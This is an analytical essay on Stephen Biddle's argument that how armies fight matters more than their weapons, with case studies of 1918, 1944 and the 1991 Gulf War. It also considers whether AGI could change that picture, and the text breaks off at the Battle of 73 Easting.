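# Stephen Biddle's case against technology-driven military revolutions, and whether it applies to AGI

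## The dispute over technology and military revolutions

Stephen Biddle is an American political scientist who studies why armies win and lose battles. Since the mid-1990s he has argued that how a force fights affects the outcome more than its weapons do, and that most predictions of a technological revolution in land warfare have overstated the change. He has argued this against much of the American defense establishment, which came out of the 1991 Gulf War believing that sensors, computer networks and guided weapons had changed war permanently. Forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform war resemble earlier forecasts about other technologies, and Biddle's record is a reason to discount them, provided that AI is the same kind of thing as a tank or a guided missile.

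### Three explanations of victory

For a 2004 book, Biddle surveyed the research on military success and found three kinds of theory. *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) describes them. It comes from the Dupuy Institute, an American research group that works from the statistics of past battles.

Theories of numerical preponderance hold that the larger side wins, whether analysts count troops, population, economic output or military spending. More careful versions measure troop density on the ground held, or adjust the count for quality. These theories include the familiar rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, and they underlie many of the measures of national power that international relations scholars use.

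The Dupuy Institute distinguishes two versions of the theory that technological superiority decides wars. In the systemic version, the weapons of an era favor either attackers or defenders in general. The machine gun favored defenders, and the tank later shifted the advantage back to attackers. The dyadic version compares two particular opponents and gives the edge to the one with the better tanks, aircraft or missiles. Much combat modeling relies on the dyadic version, using equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. In their simplest form for aimed fire, side A loses soldiers at the rate βB and side B loses them at the rate αA, where A and B are the numbers still fighting and α and β are the killing power of one soldier or weapon on each side. If both fight to the end, A wins when αA² is greater than βB². The number of soldiers is squared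 but their killing power is not, and tactics have no effect unless the modeler builds them into the values of α and β. Yet an army that keeps most of its soldiers behind cover lowers the enemy's coefficient even if neither side's equipment changes.

The remaining theories concern force employment, the doctrine, tactics and operational methods by which an army uses its people and weapons. Staff officers and military historians have always reasoned this way, often adding morale, experience and leadership. According to the Dupuy Institute, international relations theorists largely ignore force employment, while combat modelers tend to hold it constant or leave it out because they think nobody can measure it.

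Biddle argued that all three families were plausible but lacked solid proof. Nobody had found good evidence for the three-to-one rule or Lanchester's equations, and he conceded that forecasts based on force employment had a poor record too. He set out to specify force employment closely enough to test it against the alternatives.

### What believers in a revolution claimed

A revolution in military affairs (RMA) is a sudden change in how wars are fought, usually credited to new technology combined with new methods and organization. The US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute traced the idea to the Soviet concept of a "Military Technological Revolution," which American analysts broadened in the 1990s. *Cavalry to Computer*, an essay published in The National Interest in the years after the Gulf War, defines an RMA as what occurs when new technologies enter a significant number of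 military systems and combine with new operational concepts and adapted organizations to alter the character of conflict, often raising military effectiveness tenfold or more. The essay counts as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century, from the English longbow to nuclear weapons.

Technology alone does not meet this definition. *Cavalry to Computer* lists four elements (technological change, systems development, operational innovation and organizational adaptation) and treats each as necessary but insufficient. Its clearest example is the campaign of 1940, when British and French armored forces roughly equaled Germany's in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios, but Germany had worked out how to combine them and built the formations to do it. Biddle could accept most of that account, but he disputed the further belief that the 1991 war had begun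 a new era.

That belief grew out of the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands while losing only 240 attackers (Biddle 1996, *Victory Misunderstood*). Before the war, most planners had expected future land wars to be decided by armored breakthroughs, with aircraft and missiles in support. Afterwards, many expected long-range precision strikes to do most of the destruction and the struggle for information to replace the breakthrough battle as the decisive contest. Sensors would find the enemy, networks would pass on the location, and guided weapons would hit the target before ground troops had to fight at close range.

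*Network Centric Warfare* (Cebrowski and Garstka, 1998) gave this vision its best-known name. Arthur Cebrowski was a US Navy vice admiral who later directed the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation. In the approach he promoted, scattered units feed what they see into a common picture, and each unit can then act on the commander's intent without waiting for detailed orders. The U.S. Army War College calls this last step "self-synchronization." Such a force should decide and strike faster than an enemy who sends reports up a chain of command and waits for instructions.

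Advocates presented the concept as more than hardware. *An Emerging Military Response to the Information Age* describes it as concerned with human and organizational behavior and "not narrowly about technology." Critics still thought the promised results were extravagant. In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Hammes, a colonel in the US Marine Corps, read Cebrowski and Garstka as predicting such total dominance of the battlefield that enemies would have to submit. He pointed out that they had supported this prediction with studies of business firms. A business competitor has less reason than an enemy army to jam a network, feed it false information or hide from it.

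Officials remained confident for some years despite such criticism. In the Office of Force Transformation's *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, Cebrowski said progress was already evident in Afghanistan and Iraq. The US Air Force led the development of effects-based operations, a related doctrine for planning attacks around their wider effects on an enemy as well as the damage they did. According to the Dupuy Institute, General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, ordered his staff in 2008 to stop using the concept because he considered its principles "fundamentally flawed." The Air Force continued to use the concept after his order.

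The US Army based the largest equipment plan in its history on these ideas. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012) describes an attempt to build a whole brigade from scratch, with new vehicles, drones, sensors and doctrine joined by a wireless network. The Army wanted combat-ready vehicles under 20 tons, less than a third of the weight of its main tank, so that a C-130 transport aircraft could carry them. Armor that light would not stop a heavy shell, so crews would rely on information to "see first, decide first, act first" and destroy an enemy before he could shoot. The Lexington Institute's *Future Combat System* puts the goal at 15 brigades by 2025. Estimates of the total cost rose from $92 billion to more than $200 billion, according to the Armed Forces Journal's *An armor opportunity* (2009). In April 2009, after the Army had spent about $20 billion, Defense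 Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the manned vehicles. He doubted that awareness could make up for missing armor, and Charette's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated* reports that he thought the design neglected the lessons of close-quarters fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. RAND found that air transportability and real-time tactical intelligence, the two capabilities the design most depended on, had the weakest technical foundations, and that the Army had treated wargames as proof of concepts when wargames could only explore them. It also judged the Army's intent largely correct and blamed the execution. No brigade ever fought with the full system, so the cancellation is better evidence that the planners were overconfident than that all their ideas were wrong.

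### Biddle's alternative

These doubts predate the RMA debate. In a 1964 study for the US Army, Trevor Dupuy, an American soldier and historian, found that weapons had grown far more lethal over the centuries while average daily casualty rates in battle had fallen since about 1600. He attributed the fall to adaptation, mainly soldiers spreading out. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary of his work, he could name only six tactical systems in history that had matched weapons and methods well enough to win decisively with few losses, and only one class of weapon, strategic nuclear arms, that had changed the conduct of war or the balance of power by itself. The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) describes a split after the 1991 Gulf War between "technocrats," who credited the coalition's victory to its equipment, and "humanists," who credited it to better-trained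 people.

Biddle fits neither label. He studied fine arts and then public policy at Harvard, and from 1987 to 1997 he worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that serves the Pentagon. He later taught at the Army War College and George Washington University, joined assessment teams at the American headquarters in Baghdad and the allied headquarters in Kabul, and moved to Columbia University in 2018. He has spent much of his career on the same quantitative modeling that he criticizes for leaving out tactics.

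His 1996 article, *Victory Misunderstood*, set out the idea on which his later work rests. Biddle argued that skill and technology interact, so neither the coalition's new weapons nor Iraq's poor tactics could have produced the outcome of the 1991 Gulf War without the other. To take an invented example, suppose an old missile destroys half the vehicles its crew can see and a new one destroys all of them. Against an army that leaves 80 of its 100 vehicles in the open, the new missile destroys 80 vehicles instead of 40. Against an army that hides all but four, it destroys four instead of two. The new missile is twice as effective in both cases, but a planner who knows only its performance cannot predict whether it will destroy most of an army or very little of it.

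Biddle extended the argument in 2002 with *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, a monograph on the campaign in which American bombers, special forces and Afghan allies had just driven the Taliban from power. Many people saw the campaign as another sign of a military revolution, but Biddle found much of it familiar. That year he and two colleagues also published a paper in *Military Operations Research* on how skill and technology interact in combat.

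Biddle set out his full theory in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that force employment has become steadily more important since 1900 because it allows troops to survive increasingly lethal weapons. He calls the most effective methods the "modern system"; armies developed them in 1917-18 to reduce their exposure to fire. The book tests the claim on three campaigns, from 1918, 1944 and 1991, and with statistics and computer simulation. The Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, draws out its forecast that the important gap in future will be between states that have mastered these methods and states that have not. Better weapons widen that gap because they do more damage to unskilled armies, while skilled ones still evade much of their effect. Richard Kugler's review of *Military Power* states the thesis moderately, saying that doctrine matters as much as numbers or technology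 in deciding outcomes.

*Nonstate Warfare* (2021) extended the inquiry to guerrillas, warlords and militias. In 2023 Biddle published a *Foreign Affairs* article on the war in Ukraine, where drones, satellite links and guided rockets were in use. Its subtitle stated that new technology had not revolutionized the fighting there. In a short version for Military Times (2023), he wrote that the sometimes new tools had mostly not produced new results, because both armies had adapted, chiefly by dispersing and using cover and concealment. He granted that evolutionary change is still change and that the US military would have to keep adjusting, but he rejected the call for a dramatic break with existing doctrine and equipment.

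### Why artificial general intelligence raises a new question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, including planning and command. Definitions vary, but those two abilities matter most for a theory of battle.

Biddle's historical cases largely show how much it mattered whether commanders used tools such as tanks, radios and guided bombs well or badly. An AI program that only picks out vehicles in drone footage is another such tool. Like the better missile in the example above, it will be less effective against an enemy who hides well. AGI might also supply the skill. It could plan the attack, time the artillery to the infantry's advance, notice that a reserve stood too far forward and explain to an inexperienced officer how to correct it. It could also help the careless army in the example get its 80 exposed vehicles under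 cover. Biddle argues that this kind of change decides battles, so a reader could accept everything he wrote about past technologies and still expect AGI to matter a great deal.

It is much less certain that it would work out that way. Knowing the right method is only part of force employment, because thousands of people have to carry it out under fire, and an army has to be willing to train and trust them. Institutions can also be slow to adopt what is available to them. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) uses autonomous drones as a test case and counts eight bottlenecks between the Pentagon and the rapid AI transformation it has called for. Dupuy also thought that how quickly armies absorbed new weapons depended more on their leaders than on the inventors.

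Specialists have not agreed on what would count as a revolution. Steckler writes that AI-enabled command systems and cheap drones are already reshaping battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, finds that strategic bombing failed again in the air war on Iran, even with AI's help. In October 2026 Horowitz, Pettyjohn and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Revolution in Military Affairs Good For?*, were still discussing what makes an RMA revolutionary, whether one is happening now and whether it amounts to more than drones and AI. The question remains unsettled partly because the two sides apply different tests. *Cavalry to Computer* looks for a large rise in effectiveness once armies have reorganized around a technology, and allows that this may take decades. Biddle asks whether results such as casualties and tank losses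 depart from the long historical trend.

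## How the modern system works: the Western Front in 1918 and Normandy in 1944

Biddle's theory starts from a change in weapons. In the decades before 1914, armies acquired magazine rifles, machine guns, and field guns that absorbed their own recoil, which let a crew fire many rounds a minute without re-aiming after each one. A few dozen men in a trench could now stop an attack that would have succeeded two generations earlier. In his introduction to *Military Power*, Biddle argues that by 1914 moving troops in mass across open ground had become suicidal. He thinks later weapons have mainly increased the distance at which this is true.

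The generals of the First World War first tried to solve the problem with more shells. Before attacking on the Somme on 1 July 1916, the British fired about 1.5 million shells at the German lines over a week. They suffered some 57,000 casualties on the first day of the attack. Many of the defenders had sat out the shelling in deep dugouts, and they knew from the length of the bombardment where the attack would come. When the shelling lifted, they only had to reach their machine guns before the British infantry arrived.

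Over the next two years both sides found a better answer by trial and error. According to Biddle, their armies had converged on much the same methods by 1918, which he treats as the great military innovation of the century. These methods were all meant to reduce exposure, the share of a force that the enemy can see and hit at a given moment.

### How attackers survive

An attacker starts with cover and concealment. Cover, such as a bank of earth, stops bullets, while concealment, such as a hedge or darkness, keeps the enemy from aiming accurately. Using them slows the advance, because a sheltered route is usually longer than the direct one. It also breaks up formations, because folds in the ground do not run in parallel lines toward the objective.

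Dispersion means spreading troops out. A shell that lands among scattered soldiers hits fewer of them, and a group of eight can hide in a hollow too small for two hundred. But scattered troops are harder to control. A company commander in 1914 could direct a line of men by voice and example, but one whose men are spread over several fields cannot see most of them, and frightened soldiers who are out of sight may stay where they are.

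Attackers eventually have to cross ground without shelter. They do so under suppressive fire, which keeps the defenders' heads down whether or not it kills them. Suppressing defenders requires far less accuracy than destroying them, but it works only while the firing continues. If the shelling stops when the infantry still have 200 meters to go, the defenders have time to man their guns. If it continues too long, the shells hit the attackers. The gunners and the infantry therefore have to rehearse together, and the infantry have to advance much closer to their own side's exploding shells than they instinctively would.

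No headquarters can plan all this in detail, because each squad faces different ground. The modern system therefore depends on small-unit independent maneuver, in which sergeants and lieutenants choose their own routes and decide when to fire or move. Armies have to train these junior leaders to a standard once expected of much more senior officers, and their superiors have to let them make these decisions.

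Combined arms uses different weapons together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. A tank can cross ground swept by machine guns, but its crew sees badly and may drive past a hidden anti-tank gun at close range. Infantry can find that gun, and artillery can suppress the gun's crew but cannot occupy the position afterwards. An army gets this benefit only if its branches can communicate, move at compatible speeds and trust one another's timing.

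On a larger scale than the single fight, an attacker holds most of the front thinly and masses troops at one point, which Biddle calls differential concentration. This can make an army much stronger at that point even if the two sides are equal overall. The troops gather secretly, usually at night, because a crowded assembly area is an exposed target.

The commander can then seize a limited piece of ground, dig in and repeat the process, which lowers both the risk and the reward. Or he can try to break through the whole defended zone and overrun the headquarters, guns and supplies behind it. Breakthroughs are rare, but a successful one takes a great deal of ground quickly, with low losses among the attackers. In both kinds of attack, troops using the modern system advance at a moderate pace, because taking cover in every ditch is slower than driving straight down a road but makes them more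 likely to reach their objective.

### How defenders survive

Defenders also hide, disperse and combine their weapons, but they face a further problem because the attacker chooses where to strike. A defender who spreads his forces evenly along the front line will be weak at the point of attack, because most of his army will be elsewhere.

The first remedy is depth, which means the defender places positions one behind another over several kilometers instead of packing the front trench. The opening bombardment then hits only part of the force. The attackers lose men, order and time at each position they take, and their infantry move further from their own guns. But depth leaves the forward positions weak, so a commander has to accept losing some ground, and often the troops holding it.

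The second is reserves, troops held back so that they can go to the threatened sector once the defender has identified it. Troops in the front line are hard to move, because leaving their shelter exposes them and because the attacker usually makes smaller attacks along the rest of the front to pin them there. *Defense at Low Force Levels* (Biddle, Gray and colleagues, 1991) describes the choice between forward troops and reserves as a trade between time and mass. Forward troops are available at once, but only a fraction of them are in the right place, while reserves can all go there but arrive late.

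Some of those reserves may counterattack. An attacker who has pushed a narrow corridor into the defense has two long flanks, which he must guard with troops who would otherwise be advancing. Those troops dig in under fire on ground they have just captured, and their reserves have to share the corridor's few roads with supplies for the spearhead. If the defender cuts the corridor, the best attacking units run short of fuel and ammunition. For this reason Biddle and colleagues judged counterattack easier than attack, other things being equal.

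### From exposure to predictions

An example with invented numbers illustrates the core of the theory. Suppose an army's hourly losses equal its size, multiplied by the share of its soldiers who are exposed, multiplied by the chance that enemy fire kills an exposed soldier in that hour. An army of 10,000 that advances entirely in the open against weapons that kill 2 percent of exposed soldiers an hour loses 200 men an hour. If weapons become ten times deadlier, the same army advancing in the same way loses 2,000. A second army of 10,000 that has learned to keep nine tenths of its soldiers under cover exposes only 1,000 to the new weapons and loses 200, as many as the first army lost to the old ones.

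Biddle forecasts this widening gap between skilled and unskilled armies. By the same reasoning, when two skilled armies meet, results should change little as weapons improve, because better protection offsets greater killing power. An observer who saw only the unskilled army's defeat would therefore give the new weapon too much credit, and one who saw only the skilled armies' stalemate might give it too little.

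The arithmetic also shows that a skilled army's losses stay level only if its exposure falls as fast as lethality rises. An army that dispersed only as much as armies did in 1918 would have been in serious trouble by 1944, when aircraft could attack its columns far behind the front. The principles of the modern system therefore last, but armies have to apply them more and more strictly. Biddle thinks they can keep up, because weapons have improved far less against covered and hidden targets than against exposed ones.

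In Biddle's theory, a larger army can use its extra troops only if they survive long enough to fight. *Introduction* therefore treats superior numbers as potentially decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how the two sides fight. It cites the North Vietnamese army of 1965-72 as a poorly equipped force that an analyst counting weapons would have underrated.

### The formal model

Biddle wrote his theory as a set of equations so that it could be proved wrong in specific ways. The earliest full version is in the 1991 paper on whether armies could still defend long frontiers after shrinking from their Cold War size. It treats a campaign as a race in which the attacker tries to break through at a chosen point before the defender's reserves reach it.

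The main inputs are the strengths of the two armies, the length of the frontier and the width of the attack. The defender puts a fraction *f* of his total strength *B* forward, in *n* lines one behind another, and keeps the rest in reserve. If the frontier has length *W* and the attack covers a width *a*, the strength of each defending line in the path of the attack is

*f* × *B* × *a* ÷ (*n* × *W*)

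Suppose, as an invented example, that a defender has 1,000 vehicles and four defensive lines along a 200-kilometer frontier, and the attack is 20 kilometers wide. If he puts 80 percent of the vehicles forward, spread evenly, 80 stand in the path of the attack, 20 on each line, and 200 wait in reserve. If he puts only 50 percent forward, 50 stand in the path of the attack and 500 wait in reserve. He then has 30 fewer vehicles where the attack comes on the first day, but 300 more that he can send there later. Whether this is better depends on how fast the reserves move and how long the 50 vehicles can hold.

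The defender can also withdraw part of each line before the attackers overrun it and use the survivors to form new lines further back. If a fraction *w* of every line gets away, Biddle and colleagues calculate the total number of lines that the attackers will have to fight through as

(*n* − *w*) ÷ (1 − *w*)

If a defender starts with four lines and half the troops in each escape, the survivors can man two more lines, and the survivors of those two can man one more. That makes seven lines in total, compared with only four for a defender who forbids retreat.

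The attacker's main decision is his speed. In a faster assault, he suffers more casualties at each defensive line, because hurried troops use less cover and do less to suppress the defenders. A slower assault gives the defender's reserves time to arrive. The model treats the battle as a game in which the attacker picks the speed that gains him the most ground. The defender picks the share of his army to place forward, the depth of his position, the share of each line to withdraw and the share of his reserves to use for counterattack. He looks for the combination that minimizes the most ground the attacker can gain. The equations are too complex to solve directly, so a computer searches for the answer, using loss rates fitted to a detailed simulation of smaller fights.

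The attacker in this game sees the defender's choice before making his own. The assumption is deliberately harsh, because a defense that holds against an attacker who has seen it should also hold against one who has to guess. Even so, Biddle and colleagues rejected the common belief that a successful defense needs a fixed minimum of troops, usually put at one division for every 25 to 30 kilometers of front. Thinner defenses did favor the attacker in their model, but how much depended on the size of the attacking army and on both sides' weapons and doctrine. A defender who adapted could hold at very low densities.

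The appendix to *Military Power* contains a later version of the model with three outputs: casualties, ground gained and the length of the campaign. These match Biddle's definition of military capability, in which a strong attacker destroys the defending force and takes its territory quickly while losing few troops, and a strong defender prevents this. A single score would hide trade-offs between these aims, such as when an army can finish a war sooner only by accepting heavier losses.

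*Blitzkrieg reconsidered* (2015) is one of the few attempts to apply the book's equations to a new war, the five-day war between Russia and Georgia in 2008. The equations measure a side's level of technology by the average date at which its main aircraft and armored vehicles entered service. They assume that a defender who does not use the modern system has half of his forward troops exposed, and they predict a breakthrough when the attacker's gain exceeds the depth of the defense. The model wrongly predicted that the Russians would not break through. Russian troops covered between 20 and 60 kilometers in a day, which under the equations is far too fast for a breakthrough unless about 95 percent of the Georgians were exposed. The article suggests that the shock of the Russian advance broke the Georgian units' morale and cohesion. If so, the model omits an important effect of speed, which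 can defeat an army by frightening it as well as by outrunning its reserves.

### Operation Michael, March 1918

Biddle chose to test his theory on historical battles that his rivals' theories should explain well. According to the Ashbrook Center's review, the cases he chose seem to favor explanations based on numbers and technology. Success in these cases would be stronger evidence for his theory than success in a battle that any theory could explain.

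Germany launched Operation Michael, a major offensive, on 21 March 1918. Russia's collapse had let Germany move divisions west, and its commanders wanted to win before American troops arrived in strength. They attacked the British Third and Fifth Armies on a front of about 80 kilometers.

Someone who explains battles by technology would have expected the attack to fail. Machine guns still favored the defender, and the Germans had only a handful of tanks, far fewer than the British. They had no decisive overall advantage in weapons and only modestly outnumbered the Allies across the Western Front. For more than three years, attackers with similar or better odds had gained a few kilometers at a time, with appalling losses.

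The German plan used nearly all of the attacker's methods. Some 6,600 guns and 3,500 mortars fired for about five hours instead of several days. The aim was to paralyze the defense for a morning, so much of the fire fell on British batteries, headquarters and telephone lines, and included gas to force the gunners into masks. Crews had calculated their aim from maps and measurements, so they didn't need to fire practice rounds that would have warned the British. Small assault groups with light machine guns, grenades and portable mortars then advanced close behind the shellfire. They bypassed strongpoints that held out, leaving them to the troops behind.

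British methods made the Germans' task easier. The British had nominally copied the German system of defense in depth, but they had too little labor and time to build it, especially in the Fifth Army's sector. They also kept too much of their infantry well forward and too little in reserve. The first bombardment and assault therefore caught a large part of the force. Biddle regards the shallowness of this defense as half of the explanation and the quality of the German attack as the other half.

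The Germans broke through the front and advanced as much as 65 kilometers in about two weeks, farther than any advance in the west since the trench lines had formed in 1914. New methods had restored movement, but attackers still took heavy losses. The Germans lost about 240,000 men killed, wounded and missing, the British about 178,000 and the French about 77,000.

The Germans did not win the campaign. Their infantry moved on foot and their guns and supplies behind horses, over ground that the fighting of 1916 had ruined, while French and British reserves arrived by train and truck. The advance stopped short of Amiens, a rail center the Allies badly needed. In terms of the model, the attackers got through the defended zone before reserves could stop them, but did not reach anything worth capturing in time. The Germans might have done much more with a few thousand trucks, and to that extent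 their equipment did limit the result.

Critics of Biddle's reading can point to thick fog on the first morning and to German numerical superiority at the point of attack, where the Germans had more than twice as many divisions as the British. Fog helped the assault groups get among strongpoints whose garrisons could not see one another, but it had lifted on much of the front by the middle of the first day, and the advance continued for many more days. Numerical superiority is a more serious rival explanation, but the Allies also had a large local superiority at the Somme in 1916 and got nowhere near a breakthrough.

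The new tactics would have been much weaker without light machine guns, gas shells and accurate unregistered artillery fire, all of which had been rare or unknown in 1914. Both sides had them by 1918, so a German lead in technology cannot account for the result. The battle shows that these methods could break the deadlock without tanks, but not that they would have worked with the weapons of 1914.

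### Operation Goodwood, July 1944

Twenty-six years later the British attacked near Caen in Normandy with nearly all the advantages the Germans had lacked. Reynolds, a retired major general, describes the pressure on the British in early July 1944. Five weeks after the D-Day landings the Allies had no large working port, an American attempt to break out had failed, and they still held too little ground for the airfields they needed. German infantry divisions were also arriving to free the armored divisions for a counterattack.

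The British greatly outnumbered the Germans. HistoryNet counts three British tank divisions with 1,200 tanks and five infantry divisions, against several thousand German infantry with about 330 tanks and assault guns, 150 anti-tank guns and 350 mortars and artillery pieces. That is more than three and a half British tanks for every German armored vehicle, which exceeds the three-to-one rule. The imbalance was even greater in the air. According to HistoryNet, more than 4,500 Allied aircraft flew in support on the first day and dropped some 7,700 tons of bombs, nearly half of that tonnage in under 45 minutes.

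Both of the rival theories therefore predict success, since the attacker had the numbers as well as the tanks and aircraft.

On 18 July the bombing stunned the German troops nearest the front, and for the first few hours British tanks drove south almost unopposed. But the Germans had built their defense in layers. History of War's *Operation Goodwood, 18-20 July 1944* places two infantry divisions in front, one of them inexperienced, and a weakened armored division just behind them. Field guns, rocket launchers and anti-tank guns, including the powerful 88-millimeter type, stood on the Bourguébus ridge further south. British intelligence had judged the defended zone to be no more than 5 miles deep, but it was roughly twice that. Many of the guns on the ridge had survived the bombing.

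British tactics made the problem worse. The armored divisions had to cross a few bridges and pass through narrow lanes in a British minefield, so they entered the battle one after another. The leading division's infantry stayed behind to clear villages while its tanks went on alone across open grain fields toward the ridge, beyond the useful range of most of their artillery. The tank crews could not find the hidden guns shooting at them, and they had no infantry alongside who could. German tanks from the reserve then joined the defense.

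After three days the British had advanced about 11 kilometers at most and had not broken through. Estimates of their tank losses run from about 300 to 500, depending on how historians count vehicles that workshops later repaired. British and Canadian casualties came to about 5,500, and the Germans lost perhaps 75 to 100 tanks and assault guns.

Biddle presents the battle as the opposite of Michael. In 1918 a skilled attacker without tanks broke a shallow defense, while in 1944 a badly coordinated attacker with tanks and bombers failed against a deep one. If the tank had ended the superiority of the defense, the results should have been reversed.

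An independent study supports much of this. In *Breakthroughs*, Posen, Heginbotham and colleagues (2009) compared five armored offensives on the Western Front in 1944, chosen because the armies were reasonably close in competence. They found that at Goodwood the British had almost every material advantage but did almost everything else wrong, while the Germans did most things right. Posen and colleagues called this nearly conclusive evidence that material superiority is not enough against a competent enemy. But they conceded that the cramped ground alone might have doomed the operation, and that with easier terrain and some luck the British might have succeeded through material strength alone, though the researchers doubted it.

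Better German equipment is another possible explanation, though Biddle does not accept it as the main cause. Posen and colleagues rate German tanks and anti-tank weapons as substantially better than the Allied ones, and an 88-millimeter gun could destroy a British tank at a range from which the tank could not fire back effectively. The better guns made each surviving position more dangerous, but their effect again depended on how skillfully each side fought. The crews survived to use them because their positions were well hidden and far back, and they had targets because the tanks crossed open ground without infantry or artillery support.

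Some historians deny that Goodwood was a failure. General Bernard Montgomery, who commanded the Allied ground forces, later maintained that his main aim had been to hold the German armor in the east and wear it down while the Americans prepared an offensive further west. That offensive, Operation Cobra, broke through a week later. Montgomery's aims affect whether we judge Goodwood a success, but they do less to explain why so many tanks burned in front of the ridge.

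Posen and colleagues hoped Cobra would complete the argument by showing a materially superior attacker using sound methods to beat a competent defender. But they found that the German commander had made several uncharacteristic blunders. They therefore had good evidence that numbers and equipment are not enough, but no clear case showing what is. According to the book *Operation Goodwood*, NATO forces, who expected to face larger Soviet armies, studied the defense at Goodwood for half a century afterwards.

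### Why many armies cannot fight this way

Every army since 1918 has been able to read about these methods, but that has not closed the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. Biddle gives two kinds of reason why.

One obstacle to mastering the modern system is its complexity. A soldier can learn to fire a rifle in a few weeks, but learning to move with a dispersed squad, under timed artillery fire, next to tanks and on unfamiliar ground, takes repeated and expensive exercises. Short-term conscripts go home soon after they begin to master it. Governments also tend to prefer buying equipment to paying for training, because a new aircraft supports jobs and looks impressive, while a month of exercises produces little that people can see. A half-learned system may give little protection, since an enemy with advanced weapons can exploit whatever exposure remains.

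The other is political and social. A defense in depth gives up territory at the start of a war, and the people who live there, or their relatives, vote. During the Cold War, West Germany insisted on a defense well forward because many of its citizens lived near its eastern border. Strong mobile reserves can look like preparation for an invasion and alarm neighboring countries. Decentralized command requires officers to trust their subordinates' judgment, and in a divided society they often don't trust subordinates from another class or ethnic group.

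Independent officers are especially dangerous to rulers who took power by force or fear losing it that way. A captain who can organize tanks, infantry and artillery without instructions could also use them in a coup. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge examines this conflict in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). Such rulers "coup-proof" their armies by promoting officers for loyalty, restricting large exercises, keeping decisions at the top and discouraging commanders from talking to one another. Each measure damages something the modern system needs. Combined arms, for instance, is nearly impossible for units that may not train together or communicate directly.

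Talmadge's evidence includes changes within a single army, which makes it harder to attribute the results to national culture. In the Iran-Iraq War, Saddam Hussein's forces fought poorly for years under tight political control. After serious defeats in 1986, he came to fear the Iranians more than his own generals, at least for a time, so he relaxed that control over part of the army. He allowed more realistic training and gave able commanders more freedom. In 1988 those units, with mostly the same weapons, carried out well-prepared offensives and retook the al-Faw peninsula.

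Posen and colleagues also observe that officers in many Arab armies avoided decisions, partly because their rulers feared coups and discouraged initiative. They suggest that Stalin's purges had a similar effect on Soviet officers in 1941. The Soviet army later became formidable, so such weaknesses are not permanent. But Biddle lists the obstacles without fully explaining which states will overcome them, or when. This makes his argument less useful for forecasting, because an analyst has to judge an army's skill before a war reveals it.

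### Where the theory applies

In *Introduction*, Biddle limits his claims to the control of territory in medium- and high-intensity land war. According to a military historian's review of the book, his examples of medium-intensity war are the Arab-Israeli wars and the fighting in the Balkans and Afghanistan, and high-intensity war means war between great powers. He leaves out guerrilla and nuclear war, war at sea, and the bombing of cities to break a nation's will.

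These exclusions follow from the mechanism. A nuclear weapon can destroy a dispersed battalion along with the hill it is hiding behind. Ships on the open ocean have no terrain to hide in. Guerrillas depend on cover and concealment as much as anyone, but they often don't try to hold ground, and Biddle's measures of success assume that both sides want to. The theory also doesn't predict who wins a war. *Introduction* points out that a militarily weak but determined state can outlast a strong one that cares less about the outcome.

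Even within its scope, the theory depends on terrain still being able to hide people. Biddle acknowledges that sensors and weapons able to find and destroy any target regardless of terrain would overturn the modern system, because forces could no longer reduce their exposure. Writing in 2004, he saw no such technology coming soon.

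## The Gulf War of 1991 and the Battle of 73 Easting

Many people believed the United States had already used technology of that kind against Iraq in 1991. An American-led Coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about six weeks, and the ground fighting took only the last 100 hours. The Coalition had 795,000 troops, of whom 240 died, or about one in 3,300. Malkasian (2021) gives a loss rate of two to five per hundred for most earlier wars.

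Few people were surprised that the Coalition won, so Biddle set out to explain why its losses were so low. Its loss rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which military planners already regarded as a model of one-sided victory. It was less than a twentieth of Germany's in Poland and France in 1939-40.

The war killed 148 Americans, far fewer than forecasters had expected. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* collects their estimates. In September 1990, the press reported an official estimate of 20,000 to 30,000 American dead and wounded. In December, military medical staff reportedly told the defense secretary to expect 20,000 casualties, including 7,000 killed. Barry Posen, who later compared the Normandy offensives, forecast 4,000 casualties, including 1,000 dead, and 10,000 casualties at worst. Joshua Epstein, a military analyst,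 used a combat model to estimate that between 1,049 and 4,136 Americans would be killed.

According to Biddle, even the best published casualty forecast was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten. The political scientist John Mearsheimer is a partial exception. He correctly predicted a ground war of a week or less with fewer than 1,000 Americans killed, though the actual number killed was far below 1,000. He had no combat model and relied on his judgment that the Coalition's troops were much better than Iraq's.

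### The battle

Iraq had 43 divisions in and around Kuwait. Twenty-six divisions of conscript infantry held a fortified belt near the Saudi border. Nine better-equipped Army divisions stood behind them, and eight divisions of the Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's elite force, waited in the rear. On 24 February the Coalition attacked the belt near the coast, while two corps that had moved secretly into the western desert went around its open end. Conscripts surrendered in large numbers. Several Guard and Army divisions took up positions facing west to protect the Iraqi retreat, and on 26 February the US VII Corps attacked them.

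The 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment advanced ahead of the heavier divisions to find the main Iraqi position for them to attack. On the afternoon of 26 February, it was moving through a storm of sand and rain that kept aircraft away. With ordinary sights, crews could usually see 400 to 600 meters and sometimes only 100. Thermal sights, which form a picture from heat, reached 1,500 meters or more, according to *73 Easting Battle Replication* (Christenson and Zirkle, 1992). The desert had no town or hill to name the battle after, so the Americans named it after a north-south grid line on their maps.

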